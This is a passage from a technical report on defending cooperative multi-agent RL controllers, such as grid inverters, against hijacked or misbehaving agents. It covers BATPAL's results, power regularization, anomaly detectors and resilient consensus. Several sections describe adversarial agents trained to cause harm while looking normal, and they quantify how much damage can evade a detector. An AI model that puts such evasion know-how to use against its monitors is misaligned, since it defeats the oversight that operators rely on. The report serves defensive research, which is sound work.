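Kazari and Dán tested BATPAL on four main tasks, each with one hostile agent, against ten adversaries. Four came from BATPAL's own training and three from the training of rival defences. They trained the other three, ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2, separately. ACT tries only to minimise the team's reward, while DYN-1 and DYN-2 also try to look normal. The table shows the share of StarCraft games won. For comparison, they also trained a separate team against each adversary and gave it that adversary's identity.

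| Team | No attack | ACT | Average of ten adversaries | Worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents, undefended (MAPPO) | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Five agents, BATPAL | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Five agents, adversary known | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Ten agents, undefended (MAPPO) | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Ten agents, BATPAL | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Ten agents, adversary known | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

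With one of five agents hostile, ACT made the undefended team lose every game, while the team trained with BATPAL still won 72%. With one of ten hostile, the undefended team won 46% of games and the BATPAL team won 89%. The larger team did better even without a defence, probably because each member matters less.

However, ACT is a poor guide to the worst case, even though it is meant to do as much harm as possible. An adversary that had trained against EIR-MAPPO did more harm, reducing BATPAL's share of wins in the smaller battle to 38%. An adversary trained from scratch against the finished BATPAL team might reduce that share further.

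The stealthier DYN-1 also did more damage to BATPAL than ACT did in three of the four tasks. In the smaller StarCraft battle, BATPAL won 52% of its games against DYN-1 and 72% against ACT. DYN-1 was slightly less harmful than ACT to the undefended team in the same three tasks. This reversal is to be expected, because BATPAL depends on recognising the culprit, and an agent that looks normal takes longer to recognise. The most harmful adversary for an undefended team may therefore not be the most harmful for a defended one.

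The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time. These are the results for the smaller StarCraft battle:

| Version | No attack | ACT | DYN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| No beliefs | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| True victim and level instead of beliefs | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| No limit on the size of adversary updates | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Four fixed adversaries instead of severity levels | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

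Beliefs clearly matter, but the third row shows that, surprisingly, a team given the correct victim and level did much worse than one that had to estimate them. Kazari and Dán explain that a level describes how much harm an adversary does but not how it does it. A team that always receives the right label may learn one fixed response for each label, and this response fails when a new adversary of the same severity behaves differently. The last row shows that the method needs adversaries that keep adapting to the team, not just a varied set of them.

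BATPAL's weaker results matter as much for an operator as its successes:

- In the foraging game, it scored 0.35 under ACT and the undefended team 0.24, on a scale where 1 is the best normal result. On the game's own reward scale, that is about 0.52 against 0.48.
- In a battle with 11 marines, the adversary that had trained against EIR-MAPPO cut BATPAL's share of wins to 29%, while EIR-MAPPO itself won 51%.
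- In the smaller StarCraft battle, two rival defences beat it against the mildest adversary, with 84% and 79% to BATPAL's 66%.
- In a version trained for three hostile agents out of ten, it won 32% of its games when ACT controlled two agents and none when ACT controlled three.

The number of levels can also make a large difference. In the smaller battle, using three levels instead of four cut BATPAL's win rate under ACT from 72% to 16%, but in the larger battle the rate hardly changed. An operator would have to find the right number for each system by trial and error.

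### Limiting how much any one agent can do

The methods so far prepare a team to respond to a misbehaving agent. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, try to arrange the work so that no agent can do much harm in the first place. They define the power of agent j over agent i as the reward that i stands to lose if j does the worst possible thing for one step:

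power(i, j) = i's expected reward if j acts normally − i's expected reward if j takes its most harmful action now

Each agent then maximises the sum, over all steps, of its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can choose an action that earns 3 but that its partner can reduce to 0, or a safe action that earns 2 whatever the partner does. The partner's power is 3 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the agent should prefer the safe action if 2 is more than 3 − 3λ, that is, if λ is above 1/3.

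The penalty has to apply in every state the agents could reach, including states that arise only after a failure. If it applied only at the start, an agent would stop limiting the others' power after the first failure, when caution matters most.

Li and Dennis tested two ways of training agents to expect a misbehaving teammate. SBPR swaps a teammate's action for a harmful one at random, with probability λ. PRIM calculates the possible harm at every step and subtracts it from the reward. To calculate the harm, it has to return the simulator to an earlier state and try a different action.

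The main test is a cooking game in which one agent makes onion soup and the other makes tomato soup. Each agent has its own distant pot, and they share a closer one. The fastest plan makes nine soups, but it uses the shared pot, where one agent can ruin the other's soup by adding a wrong ingredient. Using only their own pots, they make eight. Agents trained with PRIM learned this safer plan, whereas ordinary training produced the faster one. With PRIM, the discounted reward was 10% lower (94.4 instead of 104.9), and each agent had about 60% less power over the other.

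In a second version, a wrong ingredient causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000, and Li and Dennis set λ to 0.0001. PRIM again gave up about 10% of the reward and avoided the risk, but SBPR's agents kept using the shared pot. With a probability of 0.0001 per step, only about one run in a hundred contained a harmful action, so the agents had few chances to learn from one. When the researchers replaced SBPR's learned adversary with one that always tried to interfere, the agents avoided the explosions, but their reward fell to 65.5.

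PRIM's caution loses 10.5 points per run but prevents explosions that would each lose about 100,000. By the earlier rule c/(c + L), it is worthwhile if misbehaviour would otherwise cause an explosion in more than about one run in 10,000.

For power grids, the definition would need two changes. It covers a single wrong action, but a hijacked inverter can keep misbehaving for hours. Also, in teams of more than two, Li and Dennis average the power of all the other agents. If one of 38 inverters had a power of 370 over its neighbour and the rest had none, the average would be 10, and the penalty would largely fail to reflect the one dangerous device.

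### The cost of caution

Kazari and Dán conclude that making a team robust does not have to reduce its performance under normal conditions. Their results support this for BATPAL but not for the other defences they tested. The table shows performance without an attack. The StarCraft figures are shares of games won, and the other figures are scores from 0 (the lowest reward in the tests) to 1 (the highest).

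| Training | Foraging | Navigation | StarCraft, 5 agents | StarCraft, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended (MAPPO) | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| BATPAL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| EIR-MAPPO | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Adversary in control half the time | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Several worst-case adversaries | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

In StarCraft, the robust teams win almost as often as the undefended team. Win rate could miss a real loss in performance, though, because it counts a narrow win the same as an easy one and all the teams win nearly every game. Foraging and navigation have finer scores, which show clear losses. EIR-MAPPO's 0.59 in foraging means about 18% less reward than the undefended team earned. The *Bayesian Game* paper found no such loss in its own foraging tests, which used a different map and number of agents.

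If BATPAL's team scores slightly higher when everyone cooperates, ordinary training must have stopped short of the best cooperative policy, as it apparently did in Chung and Zhang's voltage controller. By definition, no policy can beat the best cooperative policy under those conditions, so the higher scores don't mean that caution improves normal operation.

Whether robustness lowers performance when there is no attack depends largely on whether agents can wait to defend themselves until something goes wrong. Agents with good beliefs about whether a teammate is hostile can behave normally until they notice a problem. In the navigation task with no attack, BATPAL scored 1.00 with these beliefs and 0.81 without them, because without them the team had to use the same policy whether or not anyone was hostile.

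Some protection has to be in place beforehand, and that usually means giving something up. The cooks had to give up the shared pot before anyone ruined a soup, and the two nodes in Nisioti and colleagues' network had to keep space free before a neighbour filled it. The three power lines to the town also need protection in advance, and keeping the flow below 200 MW costs money whenever the cheapest generation would push it higher. A belief network can't avoid this expense, because lightning strikes without warning.

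Robust training also takes longer. BATPAL took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to train as ordinary MAPPO, and EIR-MAPPO took 2.1 to 3.5 times as long. For a controller that will run for years, this one-time extra training time matters little compared with a permanent performance loss of even 1%.

### When a failure cannot be undone

A StarCraft team that loses starts the next game with all its units, so an average is a sensible measure of success in the game, and most of these methods train agents for a high average. BATPAL's 72% win rate under ACT is much better than 0%, but the team still lost more than a quarter of its games. No grid operator would accept blackouts at that rate just because the average was high.

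Designers can give irreversible failures more weight by attaching a large penalty to them, as Li and Dennis did with the explosion. The result then depends on the penalty they choose and on whether the agents encounter the failure often enough in training to learn from it. In a simulator, designers can make harmful actions more common than they are in reality, because a simulated explosion does no damage. PRIM succeeded where SBPR failed because it calculated the possible harm at every step, without needing the harm to occur.

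Time is a greater problem for methods that rely on beliefs. In the example of the hijacked inverter, an agent needed three observations to become 91% certain. With a decision every three minutes, that takes six to nine minutes. The collapse in the Iberian blackout took about 90 seconds. Faster measurements would help, but the agent would still have to observe some misbehaviour before responding. Such a defence therefore suits slow problems, such as a voltage that drifts through the afternoon, better than a cascade of trips.

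The training conditions differ from reality in other ways too. In BATPAL's training, at most a fifth of the cycles are free of adversaries, while a real grid may go months without any misbehaviour. A belief network trained this way may overestimate the chance that a teammate is an adversary. The good scores without an attack suggest that this did little harm in the games, but it could do serious harm on a grid if it led the other inverters to compensate for a nonexistent fault. The adversaries in EIR-MAPPO's and BATPAL's training are also hostile from the first step of an episode, while a real intruder may wait weeks before acting.

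The severity scale would also need care because it measures lost reward, which may not match the harm to the grid. In Chung and Zhang's tests of two attacks, the one that lowered the reward more caused far fewer voltage violations. If the reward gives too little weight to overloads, an adversary that overloads a line could get the same low severity rating as one that only wastes some power. A scale based on violations or disconnected customers would distinguish them.

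So far, researchers have tested these methods in games, simple simulations and, for M3DDPG's competitors, a toy factory. The *Bayesian Game* paper lists power grid maintenance as future work. Kazari and Dán had worked with Shereen on the microgrid study but did not test BATPAL on a microgrid.

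## Detecting and containing a misbehaving agent in operation

Robust training can prepare a team for a misbehaving agent, but someone still has to find that agent and repair or disconnect it. A detector can help find it without changing the policies already in use. Detection is difficult mainly because a healthy agent's actions also change with the weather, the load and its teammates' behaviour, so an unusual action isn't necessarily wrong.

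### Predicting what a teammate will do

In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kazari, Shereen and Dán have the agents monitor one another. The method has three steps:

1. Once the team's policies are final, engineers record thousands of normal episodes and use them to train a recurrent neural network, a type that keeps a memory of earlier inputs. From agent i's own observations, the network predicts how likely teammate j is to take each possible action next.
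2. In operation, agent i compares j's actual action with the prediction and calculates a score, log(probability of the action taken / probability of the most likely action).
3. Agent i averages the scores over a number of steps and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold.

Suppose the network predicts an 80% chance that a neighbouring inverter will hold its set-point, a 15% chance that it will raise it and a 5% chance that it will lower it. Holding then scores 0, raising −1.7 and lowering −2.8. If the network gives all three the same probability, each scores 0, so a prediction this uncertain can't cause a false alarm or reveal misbehaviour.

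The researchers tested the detector in two StarCraft battles, a chase game and a foraging game. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random attacked episode as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. When an adversary controlled one agent's actions and tried only to do harm, the AUC was at least 0.979 in every game. When the adversary falsified the agent's observations instead, the AUC ranged from 0.873 to 0.999.

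In the larger StarCraft battle, where episodes lasted up to 150 steps, the alarm came within 10 steps on average, with almost no false alarms. When the attack began partway through an episode, the alarm took up to about 20 steps, partly because the average then included normal scores from before the attack. This would be a serious problem on a grid that runs for months. Suppose normal steps score −0.2, misbehaviour scores −2 and the alarm threshold is −0.5. After 1,000 normal steps, it takes about 200 bad ones to pull the overall average below the threshold, or ten hours if each step lasts three minutes. Averaging only recent steps avoids this problem, but a very short window makes the average so erratic that the threshold has to be lower to prevent false alarms.

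Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the average with a running sum and extended the method to continuous actions, such as an inverter's reactive power. The network now predicts a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a single number a, the score is

score = −(a − μ)² / (2σ²)

If the prediction is right, a healthy agent's score averages −0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.71, whatever μ and σ are. The detector therefore needs to look only for a lasting shift away from −0.5:

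C ← max(0, C + (−0.5 − score)/0.71 − w)

The constant w, for example 0.5, keeps small deviations from adding up. Suppose the predicted action is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A neighbour that keeps choosing 0.4 adds about 1.6 to C at every step, so with a threshold of 10 the alarm comes at the seventh step. A neighbour stuck at −0.8 adds about 70 and triggers the alarm at once. C falls back towards zero during normal operation, so a long period of normal behaviour doesn't delay the alarm. A second sum detects actions that stay too close to the prediction.

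The table shows results for two of the four test games. In one, five walking robots carry a package together. In the other, a team chases an opponent that can hide in forests. Damage is the team's loss of reward as a share of the loss under the most harmful policy tested.

| Misbehaviour | Robots: damage | Robots: AUC | Chase: damage | Chase: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to do harm | 100% | 0.996 | 100% | 0.995 |
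| Trained to do harm and look normal | 89% | 0.929 | 90% | 0.992 |
| Random actions | 66% | 0.995 | 66% | 0.677 |
| Small shifts of the normal actions | 32% | 0.674 | 27% | 0.884 |

In Kazari and colleagues' tests on the chase game, random actions did two thirds as much damage as the worst attack, and the detector was not much better than guessing at spotting them. These results contradict their conclusion that only attacks with very little effect can stay hidden, and their description of the loss from random actions as negligible. A broken controller may well act randomly.

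In all four games, the alarm for the most harmful policy came after fewer than five steps on average, but the average excludes episodes with no alarm.

### Who watches, and how many must agree

Both detectors need to know what the teammate actually did. When agents looked only for anomalies in their own observations, the AUC for detecting the most harmful policy was 0.61 with the walking robots and 0.55 in a simpler chase game, compared with more than 0.99 for the detector that tracked actions. A hijacked inverter could report a normal set-point while doing something else, so its neighbours would need a separate meter or an estimate from nearby voltages.

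In the tests, one agent's alarm was enough to count as a detection, but in a large team this rule would produce many false alarms. If each of 38 inverters monitors the other 37, there are 1,406 monitoring pairs. Even if each pair gives a false alarm only once in 100,000 steps, the team has about seven a day. Requiring two inverters to raise the alarm about the same neighbour in the same step would reduce this to about one every two years, if their errors were independent. But inverters on one street are exposed to the same clouds and faults, so their errors will often coincide.

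Requiring two alarms also protects healthy inverters from false reports. Under the one-alarm rule, a single hijacked inverter could report its healthy neighbours one after another until the operator had disconnected them all.

The published false-alarm rates come from episodes without an attack, so they don't show how often the detectors flag a healthy agent during an attack. This could happen often, because a misbehaving agent can push its teammates into unfamiliar situations, where their actions become hard to predict.

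### How much damage can stay out of sight

An agent that always follows its normal policy does no more damage than usual, so extra damage requires some deviation. The amount has a lower limit, which follows from the performance-difference identity. Let π be agent i's normal policy, ρ its actual policy and D the resulting loss of expected reward. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and returning to normal afterwards. The identity gives

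D = 1/(1 − γ) × average of Σₐ [π(a | s) − ρ(a | s)] × Q(s, a)

where the average is over the states that the disturbed team visits, with later steps discounted. If every action value lies between −B and B, the sum is at most B times the total difference between the two sets of probabilities. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that difference to √(2 × KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from π. Since the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average,

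D ≤ B/(1 − γ) × √(2 × average KL)

and therefore

average KL ≥ (1 − γ)²D² / (2B²)

The divergence is the average evidence per step, on a logarithmic scale, available to an ideal detector with access to both policies. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 requires evidence of about 4.6, which takes about 46 steps at a divergence of 0.1 per step.

Kazari and Dán's paper on BATPAL gives this bound with B = 1. But they assume only that each reward lies between −1 and 1, and a sum of such rewards can reach 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. With B = 100, the minimum divergence is 10,000 times smaller than with B = 1. In their StarCraft example, B is at least 15.3, which lowers the minimum from about 0.002 to less than 0.00001. The general bound is correct, but it guarantees very little visibility over a long horizon.

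We can compare two agents, each able to lose their team 99 points, with γ = 0.99. When healthy, each agent takes the wrong action 1% of the time.

- The first agent makes a decision at every step. The right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, with no later effects. To cost the team 99 points, it has to act wrongly at every step, which gives an average divergence of 4.6.
- The second agent makes a single decision at the start. The right action earns 1 at every step for ever. The wrong one leads to a permanent failure, and the team never earns anything again. A single wrong action costs 99 points, and since the first step has a weight of 1 − γ, the average divergence is 0.01 × 4.6 = 0.046.

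The damage is the same, but the second agent's deviation is only a hundredth as large on average. A detector could still recognise the wrong action with near certainty, because all the evidence comes in one step, but by then the failure has happened. This is the dangerous case for infrastructure because one switching command can start a cascade.

The evidence may also be weaker than in this example. The order to charge a battery is normal on most days. If a neighbour's predictor gives it a probability of 20%, the order barely lowers the score, even when the lines are close to their limit.

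This happened to a learned team in the foraging game of the 2023 tests. Kazari and colleagues trained an adversary that did as much damage as the worst one but set off the detector in only about 20% of episodes. They suggest that the agents' observations may have had too little in common for them to predict one another, or that the task required such precise teamwork that a slight deviation ruined it.

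### An attacker that has not yet struck

In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, Sun and Wang (2026) study a team that has to learn a safe policy while some of its members are already compromised. A central controller plans an action for every agent. A fixed group of compromised agents sees the plan and may replace its own actions. The controller then observes the reward and the next state, but not which agents are compromised or what they did.

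The objective is a policy with a high worst-case reward, like W(π) earlier in this report. The controller's total shortfall from the best possible worst case, its "security regret", splits exactly into two parts:

security regret = (best worst case − reward earned) + (reward earned − worst case of the policy used)

each summed over all K episodes. The controller can reduce the first part by learning from experience. The second measures how far the attackers held back, and experience can't reveal it.

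Suppose a controller chooses between plans A and B, and both earn 0.5 as long as a compromised agent does no harm. In one case, that agent could reduce plan A's reward to 0 but could not affect plan B. In the other case, the reverse is true. The data are identical in both cases while the agent does no harm, so no algorithm can tell which plan is safe. In at least one case, the controller will pick the vulnerable plan at least half the time. Sun and Wang use a similar pair of cases to prove that security regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes even when the reward earned shows no shortfall. A year without incidents therefore doesn't prove that a team would survive an attack.

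For the part that can be learned, they give an algorithm whose expected total shortfall is at most about

H²S√(AK)

apart from logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. The average shortfall per episode thus halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The algorithm never has to identify the compromised agents. But 38 inverters with five settings each have about 4 × 10²⁶ joint actions, so the guarantee means nothing for a team of that size. It also assumes a central policy and a method for solving a hard optimisation problem at each stage.

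Sun and Wang point out that screening messages can't undo an action that a compromised agent has already carried out. False messages are easier to handle, since the recipient can discard them before acting.

### Discarding extreme values

Agents that share measurements or learned parameters often average them. In resilient consensus, each agent discards the H largest and H smallest values it receives before averaging, where H is the number of bad neighbours it should tolerate. In the earlier consensus learning example, one agent that kept sending 10 moved four others from 0 to almost 10. With H = 1, each of the four discards the 10 and one of the zeros, so it stays at 0.

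A misbehaving agent can get past the filter by sending a value just inside the normal range, which still shifts the average slightly. Slight shifts can add up when there are many parameters. For example, 50 parameters that are each off by 0.1 can change an estimate by 5. In *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) therefore convert each neighbour's parameters into a single number, the error that the neighbour's estimate would make in the current situation, and trim those numbers instead. They prove that the team's policy comes close to a local optimum if the bad agents' policies eventually settle. *Resilient Multi agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft medoid Based Aggregation* uses the medoid, the received set of parameters with the smallest total distance to all the others, and reports better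 simulation results than with averages or medians.

Filters can also discard correct values. If five inverters correctly report voltages of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.06, trimming removes the 1.06, the only reading that requires action. Trimming therefore works much better for quantities that should be nearly equal for all agents, such as frequency, than for voltages along a street.

The third weakness is the need for a well-connected network. Suppose two groups of four inverters hold different values and are joined by a single link. The inverter at each end of the link receives one value from the other group, which looks extreme, so it discards that value and the groups never agree. The proof by Figura and colleagues excludes such cases by requiring a (2H + 1)-robust network. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more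 neighbours outside its own group. To tolerate one bad neighbour, the network must be 3-robust, which takes at least five agents if all are connected to one another. For large networks, no known method can check this property quickly in every case.

### Checking each message against copies

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) presents a method that avoids trimming. Agents pass on the Q-values they receive from their neighbours, so each value arrives by several routes. An agent accepts a value only if it receives at least 3F + 1 identical copies, where F is the number of links an attacker can corrupt in each round of communication.

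The threshold comes from counting the copies an attacker can falsify. In the first round, F corrupted two-way links can give false values to at most 2F agents, which then pass them on. In the second round, the attacker can falsify F more copies, for a total of at most 3F. Two agents that rely on each other therefore need 6F + 1 routes of this kind between them, so that 3F + 1 true copies still arrive if 3F routes fail. Under these conditions, Lee and Panagou prove that every agent's Q-values converge to the exact optimum, whereas earlier methods generally only came close to it.

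In a simulation, ten agents had to learn which pair should do each of six tasks while an attacker replaced the values on one random link per round with 10,000. All agents learned the best pair for every task, but when they used a trimming method instead, they learned a wrong pair for four of the six.

However, the proof assumes that every agent is honest and only the links are under attack. If a hijacked agent sends the same false value to all its neighbours, the copies match and the other agents accept it. Lee and Panagou cite an earlier proof that finding the exact optimum is generally impossible when agents may be Byzantine.

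It also requires a lot of communication. Their standard design for F = 1 connects seven central agents to every other agent. For 38 inverters, that takes 238 links, compared with 37 for the simplest connected network, and each central inverter passes on up to 1,369 numbers per update. However, a computer can quickly check whether a network meets the requirement.

### Relying less on one another

Instead of judging individual messages, an agent can give all of them less weight. Ballotta, Como and colleagues (2022), in *Can Competition Outperform Collaboration?*, study agents that want to agree on the average of their measurements. In each round, agent i updates its estimate by

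xᵢ ← λθᵢ + (1 − λ) × Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ

where θᵢ is its own measurement, xⱼ are its neighbours' estimates and the weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1. With λ = 0, the agent relies entirely on its neighbours, and with λ = 1 it ignores them.

For example, four working agents measure −3, −1, 1 and 3, so their estimates should all be 0. A fifth agent always sends 10, and every agent gives all its neighbours equal weight. The table shows the final squared error, summed over the four working agents.

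| λ | Error from the false value | Error from disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The best λ here is about 0.7, between full reliance and none, and Ballotta and colleagues show that the best setting is usually between these extremes. The best value depends on how badly the fifth agent misbehaves. If it sent 2 instead of 10, the best λ would be about 0.35. If every agent worked properly, any λ above 0 would only add error, so an operator who keeps this protection on must accept some extra error even when no agent is misbehaving.

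In their simulations, this approach could outperform trimming, and it still works in networks too sparse for trimming's guarantees to hold. They also found that networks whose agents all had a similar number of links withstood misbehaviour better. Lee and Panagou's seven central agents are a drawback in this respect, since a hijacked one would reach every other agent directly. But the misbehaving agents in the study only send a constant value with some noise, and Ballotta and colleagues leave intelligent attackers to future work. The agents also follow a fixed formula, so the study doesn't show how a policy trained on a shared objective would perform if it relied less on its teammates.

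### Limits outside the learned policy

All these methods leave the misbehaving device free to act, but operators can restrict it with safeguards that work the same way whatever the policy does.

The simplest safeguard is a hard limit on set-points. Suppose three lines together carry 195 MW to a town and can safely carry 200 MW. If separate hardware limits the town's battery to charging at 5 MW, neither false data nor a hijacker can push the flow past 200 MW. At night, when the lines carry only 120 MW, the battery could safely charge at its full 30 MW, but the fixed limit still holds it to 5 MW, so charging takes six times as long. A limit that changes with the flow would avoid this, but it would need a measurement of the flow, which an attacker might falsify.

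Operators can also limit how fast a set-point changes. If the battery may change its power by only 1 MW per minute, a false order to charge takes five minutes to use up the 5 MW margin. This gives a detector time to respond, though with a decision every three minutes it gets only one or two observations. Limits and detectors work well together because a limit can turn one disastrous action into a series of smaller ones, which are much easier to detect in time.

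The same idea works for data. In the earlier example, a router that could handle 100 packets a second received its usual 80 plus 30 diverted by a misbehaving neighbour. If it accepts only 15 of the 30, it handles 95 and its queue stays stable. It rejects only diverted packets, so its usual traffic still gets through.

A safety filter, or shield, checks each action against a model of the system and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. Such filters usually need information about the whole team. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to split a central shield into separate ones that agents can apply without communicating. The split can leave agents with fewer allowed actions. If two batteries may together charge at up to 5 MW, a central shield can let either of them use the full 5 MW, but two shields that can't communicate have to divide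 it in advance, for instance into 2.5 MW each. A shield also depends on accurate inputs. If a false reading puts the flow at 150 MW instead of 195 MW, the shield will let the battery charge at full power. If the shield runs on the same computer as the policy, a hijacker may also be able to switch it off.

Protection relays are harder to feed false data because they measure the current or voltage directly. But they respond only after a measurement has crossed a limit, and a trip can disconnect a line or plant that the rest of the grid needs, as happened in the Iberian blackout.

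The last option is to switch the healthy agents to a simple local rule, such as droop control. Each inverter then relies only on its own voltage reading, so false messages have no effect on it, and another agent's unusual behavior can't cause errors in a learned policy. Switching doesn't stop the misbehaving device or help an inverter whose own meter is wrong. The grid also wastes more power under local control, and many inverters switching at once can disturb the voltage, so they may have to switch one after another.

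### When the response causes the overload

Disconnecting a device that works properly can do as much harm as leaving a faulty one connected. Suppose the town needs 225 MW in the evening, with the lines supplying 195 MW and the battery 30 MW. If a false alarm leads the operator to disconnect the battery, the lines have to carry all 225 MW. They carried the same flow when the hijacked battery was charging, so losing one line would again overload the other two. If one line is already out for maintenance, the overload begins as soon as the battery is disconnected.

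False alarms are also likely to come during storms and outages, when the grid most needs help from its healthy agents. The predictors learn from normal operation, so they are least reliable when these emergencies force healthy agents to do unusual things. The unreliable health checks in the AWS outage also did their damage during the recovery.

Whether an alarm justifies a disconnection depends on the probability p that the device is really misbehaving. If leaving a misbehaving device connected costs m and disconnecting a healthy one costs h, the earlier rule for keeping a reserve applies here too, and disconnection is worthwhile when

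p > h / (h + m)

Even after a good detector raises an alarm, p may be low. Suppose the detector raises an alarm on 99% of days with misbehaviour and on 1% of normal days, and the battery misbehaves on one day in a thousand. After an alarm, the probability that the battery is misbehaving is only about 9%. With m = 100, the loss from disconnecting a healthy battery might be 1 at night and 100 in the evening peak. The threshold is then about 1% at night and 50% in the evening peak, so the operator should disconnect the battery after an alarm at night but not after one in the evening peak.

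In the evening, the operator could instead have separate hardware hold the battery at its present output until someone checks it. A healthy battery then keeps supplying its 30 MW, and a hijacked one can't start charging. This works only while the battery has energy left and the town's demand stays about the same.

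## Where such controllers are in use and what operators must show

Several grid operators now use AI in their control rooms, and at least one lets it act without human approval. None describes using a team of agents trained on a shared reward, so the evidence about such teams still comes mainly from simulators. That could change quickly, because turning an advisory tool into one that acts can take only a few months.

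### What runs in control rooms

The clearest example of software that acts alone is the Optimizer Autopilot at Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss high-voltage grid. The tool deploys control energy, the power that an operator adds or removes at short notice to correct an imbalance. According to Swissgrid (2026), it predicts how much the grid will need, picks the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. Operators regularly check the results.

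The tool grew out of several master's theses and at first only gave advice. Operators hardly used it, partly because it took up a lot of their time, and Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned the tool into an autopilot and put it into live operation.

Swissgrid describes a single tool and doesn't say how the tool was trained. Because the tool has no learned teammates, it can't have the weakness that cooperative training creates, but it could still act on false data. Suppose Switzerland is 100 MW short of power and a false reading shows a surplus of 100 MW. The tool would order 100 MW less generation, and the shortage would double to 200 MW.

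The Dutch operator TenneT's GridOptions tool checks for overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several ways to relieve them. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tool uses an optimisation method and that a person makes and carries out every decision. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* likewise describes the first AI tools in transmission control rooms as assistants. In the GridOptions evaluation, all eight users completed the 11 tasks, some with help. But the tool gave no poor advice during the test, so the results don't show whether operators would notice a mistake.

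Other announcements are harder to classify. *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (王, 2026) reports that the Yalong River Hydropower Development Company launched an "AI-powered intelligent operating model" in July 2026 for a group of hydropower, wind and solar plants with a capacity of 10 gigawatts. The label alone doesn't establish how much the software decides by itself.

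Many electricity companies use AI for tasks less direct than control, such as forecasting demand and deciding what to maintain first. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) identifies uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit as obstacles to wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Without records of this, an operator investigating an incident couldn't tell whether an agent had been hijacked or had been working properly but received false data.

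### Where learned teams stand

Grid operators are also helping researchers test learned control in simulation. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of test problems built with operators from France, Britain and Germany, includes the operators' own control rules and safety limits. Its results show that existing methods handle the physical constraints of real grids poorly. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of learned controllers that switch lines, also finds a significant gap between test cases and real grids. Its own experiments used a grid with only 14 nodes.

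*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) reports that real-world use of such controllers is limited and that policies trained on one grid often fail on another. This is a problem even for an operator that never changes its policies, because new lines, solar panels and batteries keep changing the grid.

Some warnings about teams of AI agents on power grids concern systems that don't exist yet. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses a hypothetical smart grid to look for risks, such as trading agents that all copy one another. The scenario can help engineers decide what to test, but it is not evidence of how often such failures happen.

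Learned control may be closer to live service in mobile networks, where operators increasingly buy finished policies for Open RAN from outside suppliers. These purchases don't establish how many of the policies run in live networks, or whether any were trained as a team. Policies from different suppliers may never have been trained together, in which case they could interfere with one another even if none misbehaves.

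There is no confirmed case of a team of controllers running a cooperative learned policy in live operation. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a company can install such controllers without announcing how it trained them.

### How likely a compromised agent is

On 5 December 2026, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The attackers use AI to automate much of an intrusion, from finding exposed systems to stealing data. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous"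 attacks that used automated AI tools, including some attacks on infrastructure organisations.

The technical details in the FBI's notice concern web applications, cloud services and stolen logins, not the control of physical equipment. But many solar inverters connect to their manufacturer's cloud service, so a stolen login could give an attacker access to them. In March 2025, the security company Forescout disclosed 46 new vulnerabilities in solar products and services from three large manufacturers, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. That number doesn't show how many inverters attackers have taken over, because a vulnerability only makes an attack possible and manufacturers can fix it.

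Warnings like these don't yield a probability, but an operator can calculate how the risk grows with the size of a team. If each of n devices has a probability q of being compromised within a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one compromised device is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

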